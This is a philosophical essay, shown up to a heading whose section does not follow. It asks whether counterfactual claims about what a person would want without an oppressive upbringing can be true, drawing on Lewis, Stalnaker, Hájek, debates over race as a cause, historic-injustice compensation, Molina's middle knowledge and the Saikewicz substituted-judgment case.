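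| C | Her whole upbringing, from birth | Anna, by adoption into a more equal society | New parents, and perhaps a new language | Her conception and nearly all of the outside world | Yes |
| D | Patriarchy, a century before her birth | Her society | A hundred years of different marriages, jobs and laws | History up to that date | Almost certainly not |
| E | Patriarchy, from the beginning | All history | A human past that nobody can describe | Little besides biology and geography | No |

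Counterfactual A, which removes only Anna's belief, changes the least, but the belief could easily come back. She would still remember her mother praising her for giving up her turn, and would still feel a pang when she sat down while someone else was working. Her relatives would still telephone on Thursday. An editor who also removes the shame and the habits has to decide how much of Anna to remove, and one who gives her the belief that her needs count equally is adding his own opinion.

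B is probably what most people imagine, but Anna's parents believe what they teach. Perhaps they still believe it and keep quiet for thirteen years, while Anna watches her mother eat last at every meal. Or perhaps something has changed their minds, and it would have changed much else in the house too.

Scenario C takes Anna away from all of it, but also from much that did her no wrong, such as her parents' affection and the language she thinks in. If the Anna of scenario C wanted to be a marine engineer, we would not know how much of that came from never being taught to put herself last and how much from growing up beside a harbour.

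D and E have no Anna to consult, for the reasons about conception given earlier.

Anna would probably want different things in A, B and C, and if so, whoever chooses the scenario has partly chosen the wish. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about programmers who, if humanity's extrapolated volition turned out badly, might extrapolate some other group instead, such as an imaginary civilisation of nicer people. He would allow them about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and he calls it gerrymandering to keep trying solutions until one suits you. In Anna's case, if each of the five choices had only four options, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 scenarios, or ten bits. A helper who tried them until Anna wanted what the helper had hoped for would have learned nothing about Anna, so the helper needs a rule for choosing a scenario before seeing the results.

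### What to hold fixed

Theories of counterfactuals might supply such a rule, since people make the same sort of choice in ordinary speech. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, uses an example from Frank Jackson. You are standing on top of a tall building with no net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net. We both seem to be right, because I hold the missing net fixed and you hold your wish to live fixed. In the same way, one of Anna's friends might say that if Anna had put herself first at fifteen, there would have been terrible rows at home, and another might say that she would have had different parents. Gallow would say the second friend is *backtracking*, because she supposes that something earlier would have been different too. In what he calls causal counterfactuals,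 we hold fixed everything that the supposed change does not influence.

Lewis holds that a counterfactual is about the situations most like the actual one, so his analysis depends on how we measure likeness. In 1979 he proposed a ranking. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature, the second is to keep history exactly as it was over as large a region as possible, and the third is to avoid small breaches. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. Suppose I had struck a match at noon. On this ranking, everything happens as it did until just before noon, when a few neurons in my head fire in a way the laws do not allow. I then strike the match, and the laws hold from then on. As Gallow notes, Lewis lets the past change a little, but only the very recent past.

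This works well for matches, but for Anna it keeps what the helper wanted to remove. If we ask what she would want if she had not believed this morning that her needs come last, Lewis's ranking puts the departure this morning and leaves forty years of training intact, which gives us something like scenario A. To get a rerun, we have to ask what she would want if her parents had never taught her this. But the teaching was thousands of small events, such as a remark at breakfast or a look when she took the last potato. Stopping each one at the last moment would take thousands of small breaches, which together are the widespread kind that Lewis most wants to avoid. One early breach would do better. It might lead her father to pick up a pamphlet that changed his mind, or it might put both parents on a bus that crashed, so that a freethinking aunt raised her. Either would prevent the teaching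 with one small breach, and the dates could be nearly the same. Since later resemblance counts for little, Lewis cannot prefer the pamphlet to the crash on the ground that it leaves Anna a life more like her own.

Closeness to the actual world rules out some counterfactuals. *On Being Different* observes that if "man" names a social position, the student's "If I had been a man" would hold both in a world where all gender relations were reversed and in one where only her own position had changed. The second world is much closer to ours, so we can ignore the first. But there are many ways to change one woman's position, and this comparison does not settle which one to consider.

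Philosophers also dispute how history could have gone differently if the laws are deterministic. Lewis accepts a small miracle, Cian Dorr accepts that the universe would have begun differently, and Gallow wants to avoid both, but none of these answers would help anyone choose between the pamphlet and the bus.

Causal models, which Judea Pearl and James Woodward did much to develop, avoid one of these difficulties. A modeller lists the relevant variables and writes an equation for each, showing how it depends on the others. To *intervene* is to set one variable's value, ignoring its usual causes, and then work out the rest from the equations. The modeller therefore need not explain why Anna's parents kept quiet.

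In a toy model of Anna's childhood, P is 1 if her parents tell her that her needs come last, M is 1 if her mother always puts herself last, and S is 1 if the school and the neighbours expect it of girls. Suppose Anna acquires her ideal whenever P + M + S is at least 2. In her actual childhood the sum is 3. Setting P to 0, as in scenario B, brings the sum to 2, and she grows up with the same ideal. Four of the eight possible settings leave her without it: the one with no influences and the three with only one. The model gives the outcome of each of these four childhoods, but the modeller must decide which to run. A real pervasive condition involves far more variables and also shapes the equations, for example by making a daughter copy her mother and not her father. A modeller could write in one variable for patriarchy and set it to 0, but would already have had to make every choice in the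 table to write the equations leading out of that variable.

### The dispute over race as a cause

Social scientists who study discrimination have argued about this for decades, because they too want to change one thing about a person and keep the rest. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland summed up one view as "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that this excludes race and gender as causes, because nobody can assign them to an individual. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes Holland's reason, which is that an attribute can change only if the unit that has it changes and is "no longer … the same unit". If this is right, statisticians should not ask what a black man would have earned if he had been white. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* more modestly recommends not judging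 whether race is a cause, since race often doesn't meet the conditions for inferring causation.

One way round the problem is to change only what other people perceive. Researchers send employers identical résumés under different names and count the replies. In the 1984 television sketch that Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to, Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) explains that this method avoids Holland's problem because the effect is on the decision-maker, who could meet either of two applicants, so nobody has to imagine one applicant with two races. But the method doesn't help with Anna, because it could show how employers respond to women like her, and her helper wants to know about Anna herself.

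*Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of slides (Wasow and Sen 2025), opens with Holland's maxim and asks whether anyone can randomly assign race. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow had proposed in 2016 to treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of separate features, some of which an experimenter can change. By the same method, one could ask what Anna would want if her school had expected more of her and the rest of her childhood had been the same.

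Leavitt illustrates the drawback of this with a French study from 2010. The researchers kept a job applicant's Senegalese origin fixed, varied the religion that the résumé suggested, and found that employers were less likely to respond favourably to the apparent Muslim. This isolates the effect of religion, but the French public argues about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither.

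Kohler-Hausmann has a deeper objection. She holds that racial categories came out of slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law. If so, being black affects what a person's address and education mean to other people, and no two people differ only in race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, discuss a prosecutor who is deciding whether to charge someone arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects that location if the file describes a black man and is surprised by it if the file describes a white man, so the same location means something different in each case.

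This complicates the last section's seemingly safe idea of asking what Anna would want if her parents had raised her as they raised her brother. Suppose they say the same things to both children, including that they should fight for what they want. Her brother hears this from everyone. Anna is the only girl in town who hears it, and other people dislike her when she acts on it. To give her the same upbringing as her brother, we would have to change the town as well as what her parents say.

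Kohler-Hausmann concludes that we should stop defining discrimination by counterfactuals and ask instead what the categories are and what makes the treatment wrong. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) tries to save the counterfactuals by removing unjust processes and leaving race unchanged. It compares two algorithms for sending out police patrols, one that uses past crime figures and one that uses evenly distributed cameras. The test is whether each kind of evidence would still be evidence in "nearby possible worlds" without the relevant injustice. The crime figures mostly fail, because segregation and *redlining*, the refusal of loans in minority areas, are part of the reason crime is concentrated in some neighbourhoods. The cameras pass because they would work the same way without those injustices.

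Loi and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could remove segregation without changing the whole of society. They reply that the objection is overstated, because many processes, such as the action of a drug on the body, do not depend on injustice. They also consider the worry that we cannot know what a just society would be like, and answer that reasonable confidence is enough. For example, eyewitnesses in a just society would almost certainly still report what they saw, and a person's postcode would probably no longer predict whether she repaid a loan.

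That seems right, but their confident examples come from optics, biology and perception, while what a woman hopes to become is very sensitive to her surroundings. Unlike Anna's helper, they can also leave open which nearby world they mean, because the answer about the camera would be the same in any world without redlining.

Leavitt's reply is more radical. He thinks that both Sen and Wasow and their critics assume that an effect of race must keep everything else equal, and he rejects the assumption. Let y be the prosecutor's decision, let 1 and 0 stand for a black and a white arrestee, and let v and v′ be the rest of each file. An effect of race is then

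y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

and v need not be the same as v′. At one extreme, the researcher gives both groups the same mix of addresses and criminal records. At the other, each group keeps the mix it has in society, so that the comparison may be between a black man arrested in Brownsville and a white man arrested on the rich Upper East Side. There are mixtures in between. All of these are well defined, Leavitt argues, because real or presumed descent decides who counts as black, so a file can combine either race with any address.

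The choice of counterfactual can change the finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. He found no such preference with other traits held equal, but he found one in the same data when he let the associated traits vary with ethnicity. He holds that which of these effects matters most depends on the researcher's question.

Of the work on race, this comes closest to testing premise 3, and it goes against the premise. Scenario B resembles the first extreme because it changes the teaching and keeps the surroundings, while scenario C changes both. A political scientist can choose by saying whether she wants to know how voters respond to a label or to the sort of candidate who usually bears it. Anna's helper supposedly already had a question, what Anna would want without her upbringing, but it leaves open whether her language and her love for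 her mother are part of that upbringing.

### Three rules for choosing

The most natural rule is to take the closest scenario, the one that removes the condition and changes as little else as possible. This works fairly well when the condition began late and affected one person. The man whose depression began at thirteen would have had the same parents, school and friends without it. We still have to choose between a boy who never fell ill and one who fell ill and recovered at fourteen. The second might be more cautious or want to work with sick people, but the two would probably agree about a lot.

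The rule does much worse for Anna, and not only because of ties like the pamphlet and the bus. The closer a scenario is to the actual world, the more of the condition it leaves in place. If the scenario removes only her parents' explicit teaching, her mother still eats last and the school still steers girls towards looking after people. If Anna in that scenario also wants to be more selfless at forty, a helper who relies on the rule would conclude that patriarchy played no part in her wish. The helper can avoid this by requiring that every trace of the condition be removed, but then even the closest scenario is very different from the actual world, and the answer depends on what the helper counts as a trace.

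Another rule is to consult the Anna who would have grown up in a just scenario. This requires a theory of justice. Loi and colleagues can rely on wide agreement that segregation was wrong, but it is harder to say what was wrong in Anna's childhood. One helper might say it was the inequality, because her parents asked things of her that they did not ask of her brother. Then a strict religious household that taught both children to put themselves last would be just in this respect, and Anna might grow up there with the same wish she has now. Another helper might say it is wrong to teach any child that her needs don't count, which rules that household out. The two helpers would consult different versions of Anna, and her wishes cannot settle which helper is right.

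Even a complete theory would probably allow many just societies. In one, neighbours might share the care of the old, and Anna might happily spend her life doing it. In another, paid staff would do it, and she might never think of doing it herself.

The rule also conflicts with premise 2. Only D and E have societies without any patriarchy, and Anna is in neither. C puts her somewhere more equal but changes nearly everything else in her life. The rule offers nothing for the man with depression, since perhaps nobody wronged him. His case would need a theory of health instead.

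The last rule lets the person herself, rather than the helper, choose the counterfactual. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that people's volitions should be extrapolated as they would wish. If the man says he wants to know what he would have wanted had he not fallen ill at thirteen, he has already made most of the choices needed to specify it. But Anna would judge childhoods by the standard her parents gave her, and she might well choose one in which she learned to be so selfless that she never resented a lost evening.

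Letting a better Anna choose could fix this, but only if "better" is defined without relying on what the better Anna would say. Yudkowsky points out that you cannot ask how you would define the nonsense word *flongy* if you were flongier. He thinks you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that wiser self, and repeat until the answers stop changing. For Anna, this would mean telling her about many other women's lives before she chose a childhood, then asking the woman that childhood would have produced to choose again.

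People who do this may not all end up in the same place. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different stable end points, and he does not much mind as long as each is a nice place to live. But the differences matter for Anna, because her end point is the answer to her question. An Anna adopted into a more equal society may well recommend adoption, and one with stricter parents may recommend strictness.

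A helper can at least insist on starting from the actual Anna, so that the choice is hers. Suppose that, after hearing about all those other lives, she picks a childhood with the same parents in the same town, in which they let her keep her turn now and then. It would be odd to then rerun that childhood to find out what she wants, because she has already told the helper a good part of it by choosing.

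## Whether there is a fact about what she would want

Suppose Anna and her helper have agreed on a childhood to rerun. The helper still has to find out whether the woman who grew up that way would, at forty, want to spend her life caring for relatives. Premise 4 is that there is a fact about this. Nobody can check, but that doesn't count against the premise. A definite number of birds flew over Rome on the day Caesar died, though nobody can find out how many.

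*Most Counterfactuals are False*, by Alan Hájek, quotes two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that show what a real objection would be. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is certain that it landed heads and Tweedledum is certain that it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, someone runs off with the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thinks that neither of them is right unless some further fact makes him so. The question in the second story seems to be *indeterminate*, meaning that it has no answer, rather than one they don't know.

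Premise 4 fails if the question about Anna is like the question about the coin that nobody tossed. That could happen in three ways. The description of the scenario may leave out something that her wish depends on. Chance may affect how her life unfolds, even if the description leaves nothing out. Or her wish may be one that a person settles only by choosing, and Anna never faced that choice.

### Descriptions that leave something out

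In *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, the political philosopher David Miller (2022) describes the usual way of calculating what a wronged group is owed, which is to take the resources it would have today if nobody had wronged it (Rc) and subtract the resources it actually has (Ra). But for a people whom a colonial power exploited, Rc could mean what they would have if the two had never met, or if they had traded on fair terms. These amounts differ, and historical research cannot show which is the real Rc. Miller says that anyone calculating compensation must tackle this question at some point, then assumes an answer to pursue his own topic.

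*Who Owes What?* (2019), a Pomona College political philosophy course page, points out that slavery raises the same problem. "If there had been no slavery" could mean that nobody captured and transported Africans, or that their employers in America paid them. Using the first history as the model for repairing our own would seem to require deporting the descendants of enslaved people.

Often the gap doesn't matter. If Bob takes a medicine that reacts badly with alcohol, most people would agree that he would be ill if he drank wine. But de-alcoholised wine would not make him ill. As *unspecific antecedents* explains, Hájek would conclude that the statement about Bob is false, because he thinks a counterfactual must hold however we fill in what its first clause leaves open. That seems too strict for a warning to Bob at a party, where everyone knows which kind of wine is meant. But people have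 no similar shared understanding of "if Anna had not had her upbringing". Even scenario B leaves open whether her parents still hold the belief they never teach her.

### Either she would or she would not

Many people will feel that there must be an answer all the same. Either the other Anna would want a life of caring for relatives or she would not, so one of these is true, and we merely don't know which. This argument relies on a principle called *conditional excluded middle*. If "P □→ Q" stands for "if P were the case, Q would be the case", the principle is that for any P and Q,

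(P □→ Q) or (P □→ not-Q).

Stalnaker defends it and Lewis rejects it. Eric Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, sets out their disagreement using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine about two composers, Georges Bizet, who was French, and Giuseppe Verdi, who was Italian. Consider two claims:

- If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian.
- If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French.

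Lewis counts as false both "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" and "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would not have been Italian." For him, each is true only if its second clause holds in all the closest situations where the two are compatriots, and in some of those both men are Italian while in others both are French. If he is right, the principle that one of the two conditionals must be true fails.

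Stalnaker thinks that a counterfactual is about a single situation, but that our language sometimes fails to settle which one. Suppose Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Stalnaker calls "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" neither true nor false, yet he holds that "either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not have been" is true. He can hold both views because he uses *supervaluation*, which counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. We can make the supposition precise by choosing a situation in which both men are Italian or one in which both are French. One half of the either-or statement is true on each choice, so the whole statement is true. But each half is true on one choice and false on the other, so each is neither true nor false.

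The argument that there must be an answer about Anna therefore fails on both views. On Lewis's view, its first step is false. On Stalnaker's, the first step is true, but it doesn't follow that one of its two halves is true. Conditional excluded middle probably sounds obvious because people hear "it's not the case that she would want it" as "she would want not to have it".

Someone could still insist that one half is always true and we just don't know which. Swanson considers what this would involve using two star players, Al of the Angels and Betty of the Brewers. Each nearly joined the other's team, and neither would have joined any third team. If they had been teammates, their team would have won the championship. Would the Angels have won it? We could add any number of details about Al and Betty and still keep the case evenly balanced, so anyone who thinks there is an answer must believe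 in a fact about which team would have won that depends on no other fact about the world. Swanson finds it extremely plausible that there are no such facts, but he assumes this without arguing for it, and some philosophers accept such facts.

### Chance

Hájek argues that if a process is chancy, there is no fact about how it would have turned out, however fully we describe the start. A full description would seem to solve the problem of Bizet and Verdi, since it would give them a country, but on his view it would not solve this one. He considers a coin that nobody will ever toss and the claim that it would land heads if tossed. Any fact that made the claim true would have to steer the coin towards heads, and then the toss would not be a matter of chance.

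He adds that it makes no difference if the coin is heavily biased. Someone might say that a 0.999999 chance of heads is high enough to make it true that the coin would land heads, but with that chance we should still expect about 100 tails in 100 million tosses.

1. The same reasoning applies to each toss, so the first would land heads, and so would the second, and so on.
2. If each toss would land heads, they would all land heads.
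3. But the chance that they all land heads is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 100 million times, which is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.
4. So there is an overwhelming chance that not all of them land heads, and by the same reasoning not all of them would.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other. Hájek keeps the rule behind step 2, that we can combine things that would each happen under the same supposition, and gives up the idea that a high chance is enough to make a counterfactual true. Lowering the cut-off for tails does not help, since he can always imagine more tosses. As far as we know from physics, chance also affects nearly everything. Quantum mechanics gives a tiny chance that you would not come down if you jumped. So he concludes that most of the counterfactuals people assert are false, including "if I jumped, I would come down".

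One reply is that such a bizarre outcome happens only in remote situations, whereas counterfactuals are about the closest ones. Hájek answers that someone who says this in effect denies that the outcome might happen, and a small chance does not justify that. Unlikely things happen all the time, as when a particular ticket wins a lottery. Even if the reply rescues "I would come down", it gives little support to claims about what Anna would want. A girl might want one life if she sat next to the surgeon's daughter at school and another if she sat by the window, and neither possibility is remote.

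Stalnaker's supporters would say that the claim about the coin is indeterminate, not false. Hájek objects that it sounds wrong to say that the coin *might* land tails but that it is indeterminate whether it *would* land heads. He thinks that if it might land tails, it is false that it would land heads. Gallow mentions that defenders of conditional excluded middle answer by reading "it might land tails" as a remark about our knowledge, meaning that for all we know it would land tails. This dispute matters for the logic of counterfactuals but hardly for premise 4, because whether it is false or indeterminate that Anna would want a life of care, it is not true, and neither is the opposite.

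Another reply is that a counterfactual can be true despite exceptions, as long as they are rare enough. Leitgeb (2012) gives truth conditions of this kind in terms of probability. In *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (2014), Hájek finds it surprising that conditionals should get probabilistic truth conditions when the rest of language apparently manages without them. The 100 million tosses also show that anyone who sets a fixed cut-off below 1 can no longer infer that several things would all happen from the fact that each of them would. Still, this reply captures something people mean by "would", and Hájek allows that most ordinary counterfactuals are fine to assert although they are false. If a high chance is enough, premise 4 holds for any wish that the other Anna would almost certainly have.

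Giving up the rule about combining would create a problem for a helper who consults a counterfactual self, though, because the helper wants to know the wishes of a whole person, taken together. Suppose that twenty of the other Anna's wishes each have a chance of 0.9 and are independent of one another. The chance that she has all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The helper could say of each wish that she would very probably have it, but she would be quite unlikely to have them all.

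### Choices that nobody made

Some wishes do not seem to exist before a person chooses. Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), describes a student who had to decide during the German occupation whether to join the Free French in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre argues that the student could not decide by finding out which he wanted more, because he could say he loved his mother enough to stay only if he had in fact stayed.

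The other Anna may face something similar. At eighteen she has a place at a college in the city, and her grandmother has a stroke. She may be so torn that nothing she feels that week favours either staying or going. If she stays, looking after people becomes the centre of her life, and if she goes, she may at forty feel lucky to have escaped her grandmother's illness. A neighbour's passing remark might tip the decision. There could then be a fact about which she would have chosen, but it would mostly reflect what the neighbour happened to say. When the actual Anna makes a choice like this, her family can respect it because it is hers. The helper has only an account of how the other Anna's wish would have come about, and nobody has actually made that choice.

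The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a related argument about property in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), directed at a principle of Robert Nozick's. Nozick thought people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received from someone who freely gave or sold it. Where an injustice has interfered, he proposed estimating what would have happened without it and changing people's holdings to match.

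According to Pomona College's summary, Waldron replied that we don't know what decisions people would have made. If a slave's owner had paid her, she might have invested the money well, or her son might have lost it all, so her heirs today might be owed a fortune or almost nothing. Assuming that everyone would have made economically rational choices does not fit Nozick's own theory, in which only actual agreement can transfer property. In Pomona College's example, I might have paid you to sing me to sleep if I had known how soothing your voice is, but I owe you nothing because I never agreed to pay.

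In the abstract of "Against Supercession," posted on the blog Turtle Talk in 2011, the legal scholar Douglas Sanderson takes Waldron to mean that nobody can verify such counterfactuals, but that is only the weaker part of Waldron's argument. Waldron allowed that people predict one another's free choices all the time. He doubted that even our best prediction of a choice could have the moral authority that the choice itself would have had. His argument would apply even if there were a fact about what the slave's son would have done, so it does not show that there is none.

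Some predictions about the victims of injustice are also fairly safe. Native American tribes would hardly have sold the land they needed to survive if nobody had deceived or attacked them. We can predict this without following anybody's particular decisions, because it relies on something nearly every community wants. Miller goes further and fills in missing decisions with a standard of reasonable prudence. He thinks that when victims have made their losses worse by responding badly, compensation should be Rc − Rp, where Rp is what they would have now if they had responded to the wrong in a reasonably prudent way. This may work for groups and for money, though Miller thinks it would be impossible to calculate what each individual is owed. But a helper who assumed that the other Anna chose reasonably at eighteen would first have to decide whether it is reasonable to leave a sick grandmother,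 and the resulting wishes would reflect the helper's view of that.

### Whether anything could make it true

Waldron's doubt about authority leaves open whether anything could make it true that someone would have freely chosen a particular thing. Theologians have argued about this for more than four centuries. The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows, before deciding what to create, what every possible free creature would choose in any circumstances. This is called *middle knowledge*. A favourite piece of evidence came from the First Book of Samuel. In the town of Keilah, David asks God whether King Saul will come after him there and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God says yes to both, so David leaves, and neither thing happens.

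In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977), Robert Adams goes through the candidates for what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed.

1. It cannot be the siege, because there was none. A prediction about the future can be true because the event later happens, but here there is no event.
2. It cannot be logic, because there is no contradiction in Saul staying at home.
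3. It cannot be earlier causes, if Saul's choice would have been free in the sense that nothing beforehand settled it.
4. It cannot be Saul's character or his intentions, because a free person can act out of character or change his mind.

Adams accepts that Saul's character and intentions might make it true that Saul would *probably* have besieged the town, but he cannot see how the claim could be true without "probably". If Adams is right, even God could not have told Anna's helper what she would have chosen at eighteen.

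Defenders of middle knowledge have given two main answers. One came from the Jesuit Francisco Suárez, who thought that a possible free agent has the property of being someone who would do a certain thing in certain circumstances, and that this needs no further explanation. Adams replied that he did not understand what sort of property this would be.

Alvin Plantinga rejected the demand for an explanation. He had earlier imagined Curley, a mayor who accepts a bribe of $35,000, and the official who paid it, who lies awake wondering whether $20,000 would have been enough. The official's question seems to have an answer. Plantinga told Adams he was more sure that claims about what someone would freely have done can be true than that every truth must have the kind of ground Adams wanted. He also asked what grounds the truth that someone freely did something yesterday.

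The last question has a fairly easy answer, since what the person did yesterday makes the statement true. The bribe case is harder to explain away, but perhaps the official feels that there is an answer because Curley's greed makes one answer very likely. If the chance of his accepting $20,000 were exactly one half, the official's question would look much more like Tweedledee's.

If Plantinga is right, premise 4 is true, but the facts that made it true would be strange. What Anna would have chosen at eighteen could be different even if her temperament, her affections and everything that ever happened to her were the same. However much the helper learned about her, they could work out only how likely each choice was.

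Adams's argument depends on the idea that earlier causes do not settle a free choice. Many philosophers think that a choice can be free even if a person's character and circumstances fully determine it. They can say that Saul's character and situation settled what he would have done, without appealing to Suárez's property.

### Anna's wishes in three scenarios

Adams and Hájek both still allow claims about probability. So instead of asking what Anna would want, the helper can ask what she would probably want and check whether the answer varies with the scenario.

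Of the five scenarios, Anna exists only in A (the edit at forty), B (the changed teaching) and C (the adoption). The chances below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them.

| Wish | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A say over household money | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| A life of caring for relatives | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
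| Volunteering at the refuge | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Here "she would probably want it" means that the chance is at least 0.8, and each scenario counts as one acceptable way of making "without her upbringing" precise. In scenario A, all three wishes reach 0.8. In B and C, only the wish for a say over household money does. Under supervaluation, it is true that without her upbringing Anna would probably want a say over household money, because this holds in every scenario. The claims that she would probably want a life of caring for relatives, and that she would probably want to volunteer at the refuge, are neither true nor false, because they hold only in A. Hájek's stricter rule would make both of these claims false, because each fails in at least one scenario.

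The result doesn't depend much on setting the cut-off at 0.8. The wish about money passes with any cut-off up to 0.9. The wish to care for relatives passes only with a cut-off of 0.1 or lower, which is too low to count as probable. The wish to volunteer at the refuge cannot pass at all, because the woman in scenario C lives somewhere else.

Anna's wish for a say over household money may survive so well because almost anyone would have it. If a helper tells her she would want that say, the same is probably true of her neighbours. The question of what she would want has no answer for the two wishes that make her life the one it is.

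The result depends on the list of scenarios. If we add one in which Anna grows up in a religious community that holds all its property in common, the chance that she wants a say over household money might be only 0.2 there, and then nothing in the table would be true in every scenario. Adding scenarios can remove truths of this kind but never create them. The helper no longer has to pick one right scenario, as premise 3 requires, but still has to decide which ones are acceptable.

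### Complete scenarios and definite chances

A defender of premise 4 can say that all this trouble comes from vagueness or chance, and that there is a fact in either case. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a complete scenario, with every particle in place on the morning Anna turns five, will lead to exactly one woman of forty with one set of wishes. Nobody could calculate it, but the answer would exist, as the number of birds over Rome did. If the laws involve chance, the same scenario gives each wish a definite probability, and that probability is a fact too.

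This seems right, and it shows that premise 4 is not hopeless. It also means we don't need Suárez's property. If the other Anna had a 0.95 physical chance of wanting some control over money, that would be as much a fact about her scenario as any other, and a useful one.

But this reply substantially weakens the original premise, which was that there is a fact about what she wants and that the helper would learn it and tell Anna. If chance is involved, there is only a probability that she has the wish. When that probability is 0.95, the difference hardly matters. When it is 0.5, as it is for a life of caring for relatives in scenario B, there is no wish for the helper to report. Reporting the 0.5 would be accurate but would not help Anna decide.

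If determinism is true, each complete scenario has one definite answer, but very many complete scenarios fit the phrase "her parents never taught her this". In one, her father's bus is on time. In another, it is two minutes late, and if he meets a different person at the stop, the lives that follow may diverge for good. Under determinism the actual morning leads to the teaching, so a scenario without it needs a small miracle or a different past. There are countless possibilities for each, and determinism gives no reason to prefer any of them.

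Determinism may undermine the question. *Alternative World-Histories* (2002) argues that anyone who believes both that only this world is actual and that everything in it is settled cannot reasonably make counterfactual judgments. Such a person could not reasonably be horrified that a disaster made things worse than they would have been. Most people will take this as a reason to doubt one of the two beliefs rather than to stop being horrified, and Gallow notes that many good scientific explanations rely on counterfactuals. But a defender who uses determinism to show that the question about Anna has an answer needs a reply to the paper's argument.

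The defender might pool the complete scenarios, since a large enough collection of them would give a probability even under determinism. That probability would depend on the mixture of scenarios, which the description of B does not fix. Suppose the chance that Anna wants a life of caring for relatives is 0.8 if her parents keep quiet about their belief and 0.2 if they have lost it. If scenario B contains equal numbers of both kinds of household, the chance is 0.5. If nine households in ten are the quiet kind, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

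The same thing happens if the helper averages over A, B and C. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that Anna wants a life of caring for relatives is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.7. With the weights reversed, it is 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.3, so whoever sets the weights is in effect choosing the scenario. The chance that she wants a say over household money stays between 0.9 and 0.95 whatever the weights are. Physics might determine the chances within a scenario, but it cannot determine the weights, because no random process ever selected between Anna's having quiet parents and her growing up beside a harbour in another country.

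## Attempts to answer the question in practice

Unlike philosophers, judges have to set the weights when a patient is dying and somebody must decide about treatment. Since the 1970s, American courts have had to say what people who had never been able to make such decisions would want.

### Joseph Saikewicz

Joseph Saikewicz, a sixty-seven-year-old man with a lifelong profound intellectual disability, had lived in Massachusetts institutions since 1923 and made his wishes known by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors found that he had a form of leukaemia that is always fatal. Chemotherapy would give him a 30 to 40% chance of remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. It would also make him ill immediately. He would not understand why people were hurting him, so staff would probably have to restrain him during infusions lasting up to five days. Without treatment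 he would die within weeks or months, probably in little pain.

In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the decision about Saikewicz's treatment should be the one he would make if he were competent, taking into account that he was not competent and never would be. This test requires imagining a Saikewicz who understands remission and death, though the actual patient understood neither.

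The trial judge had found that most competent patients with leukaemia choose chemotherapy. The higher court thought this had no direct bearing on what Saikewicz would choose, because other patients know what the pain is for and their hope makes it bearable. It reasoned that a useful poll would have to ask people whether they would accept treatment if they knew only that something strange was going to hurt them, that they would be taken somewhere unfamiliar and perhaps tied down, and that they could not understand the benefit. The court concluded that Saikewicz would have refused. It had already issued its order in July 1976, and he died that September without pain.

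It is hard to say what Saikewicz would have been like if he were competent. If he had been competent from birth, he would presumably not have spent fifty-three years in institutions, and he might have had a trade, a wife, and a church with views about refusing treatment. The court did not try to describe that man. Perhaps it meant the actual Saikewicz, made competent just long enough to decide. But he would then have had to judge how much a few more months of life were worth without ever having thought about it before.

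The court cited Saikewicz's age, the side effects of chemotherapy, the poor odds and the certainty of suffering, all of which it said "any individual would weigh carefully". The only reason peculiar to him was his inability to cooperate, and that is a fact about the actual Saikewicz. The judges admitted that they had to rely more on objective criteria here than in the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose father could draw on years of affection and closeness. The court seems to have worked out how chemotherapy would go for the actual Saikewicz and then attributed the conclusion to an imagined competent version of him, who supplied none of the reasons.

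The judges asked what Saikewicz would have chosen if he were competent because they wanted to treat him equally. Competent people may refuse a painful treatment that cannot cure them, and if nobody may refuse on behalf of a man like Saikewicz, he has to endure what many others would decline. But the device had an uneven history. In 1816 an English court used it to make a gift from an incompetent man's estate to somebody he had no duty to support, on the ground that he would have wanted to. In 1969 a Kentucky court allowed surgeons to take a kidney from an incompetent man for a transplant, presuming that he would have agreed because it thought both men would benefit. Judges who reason this way can presume consent to almost anything they already approve of.

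### John Storar and Brother Fox

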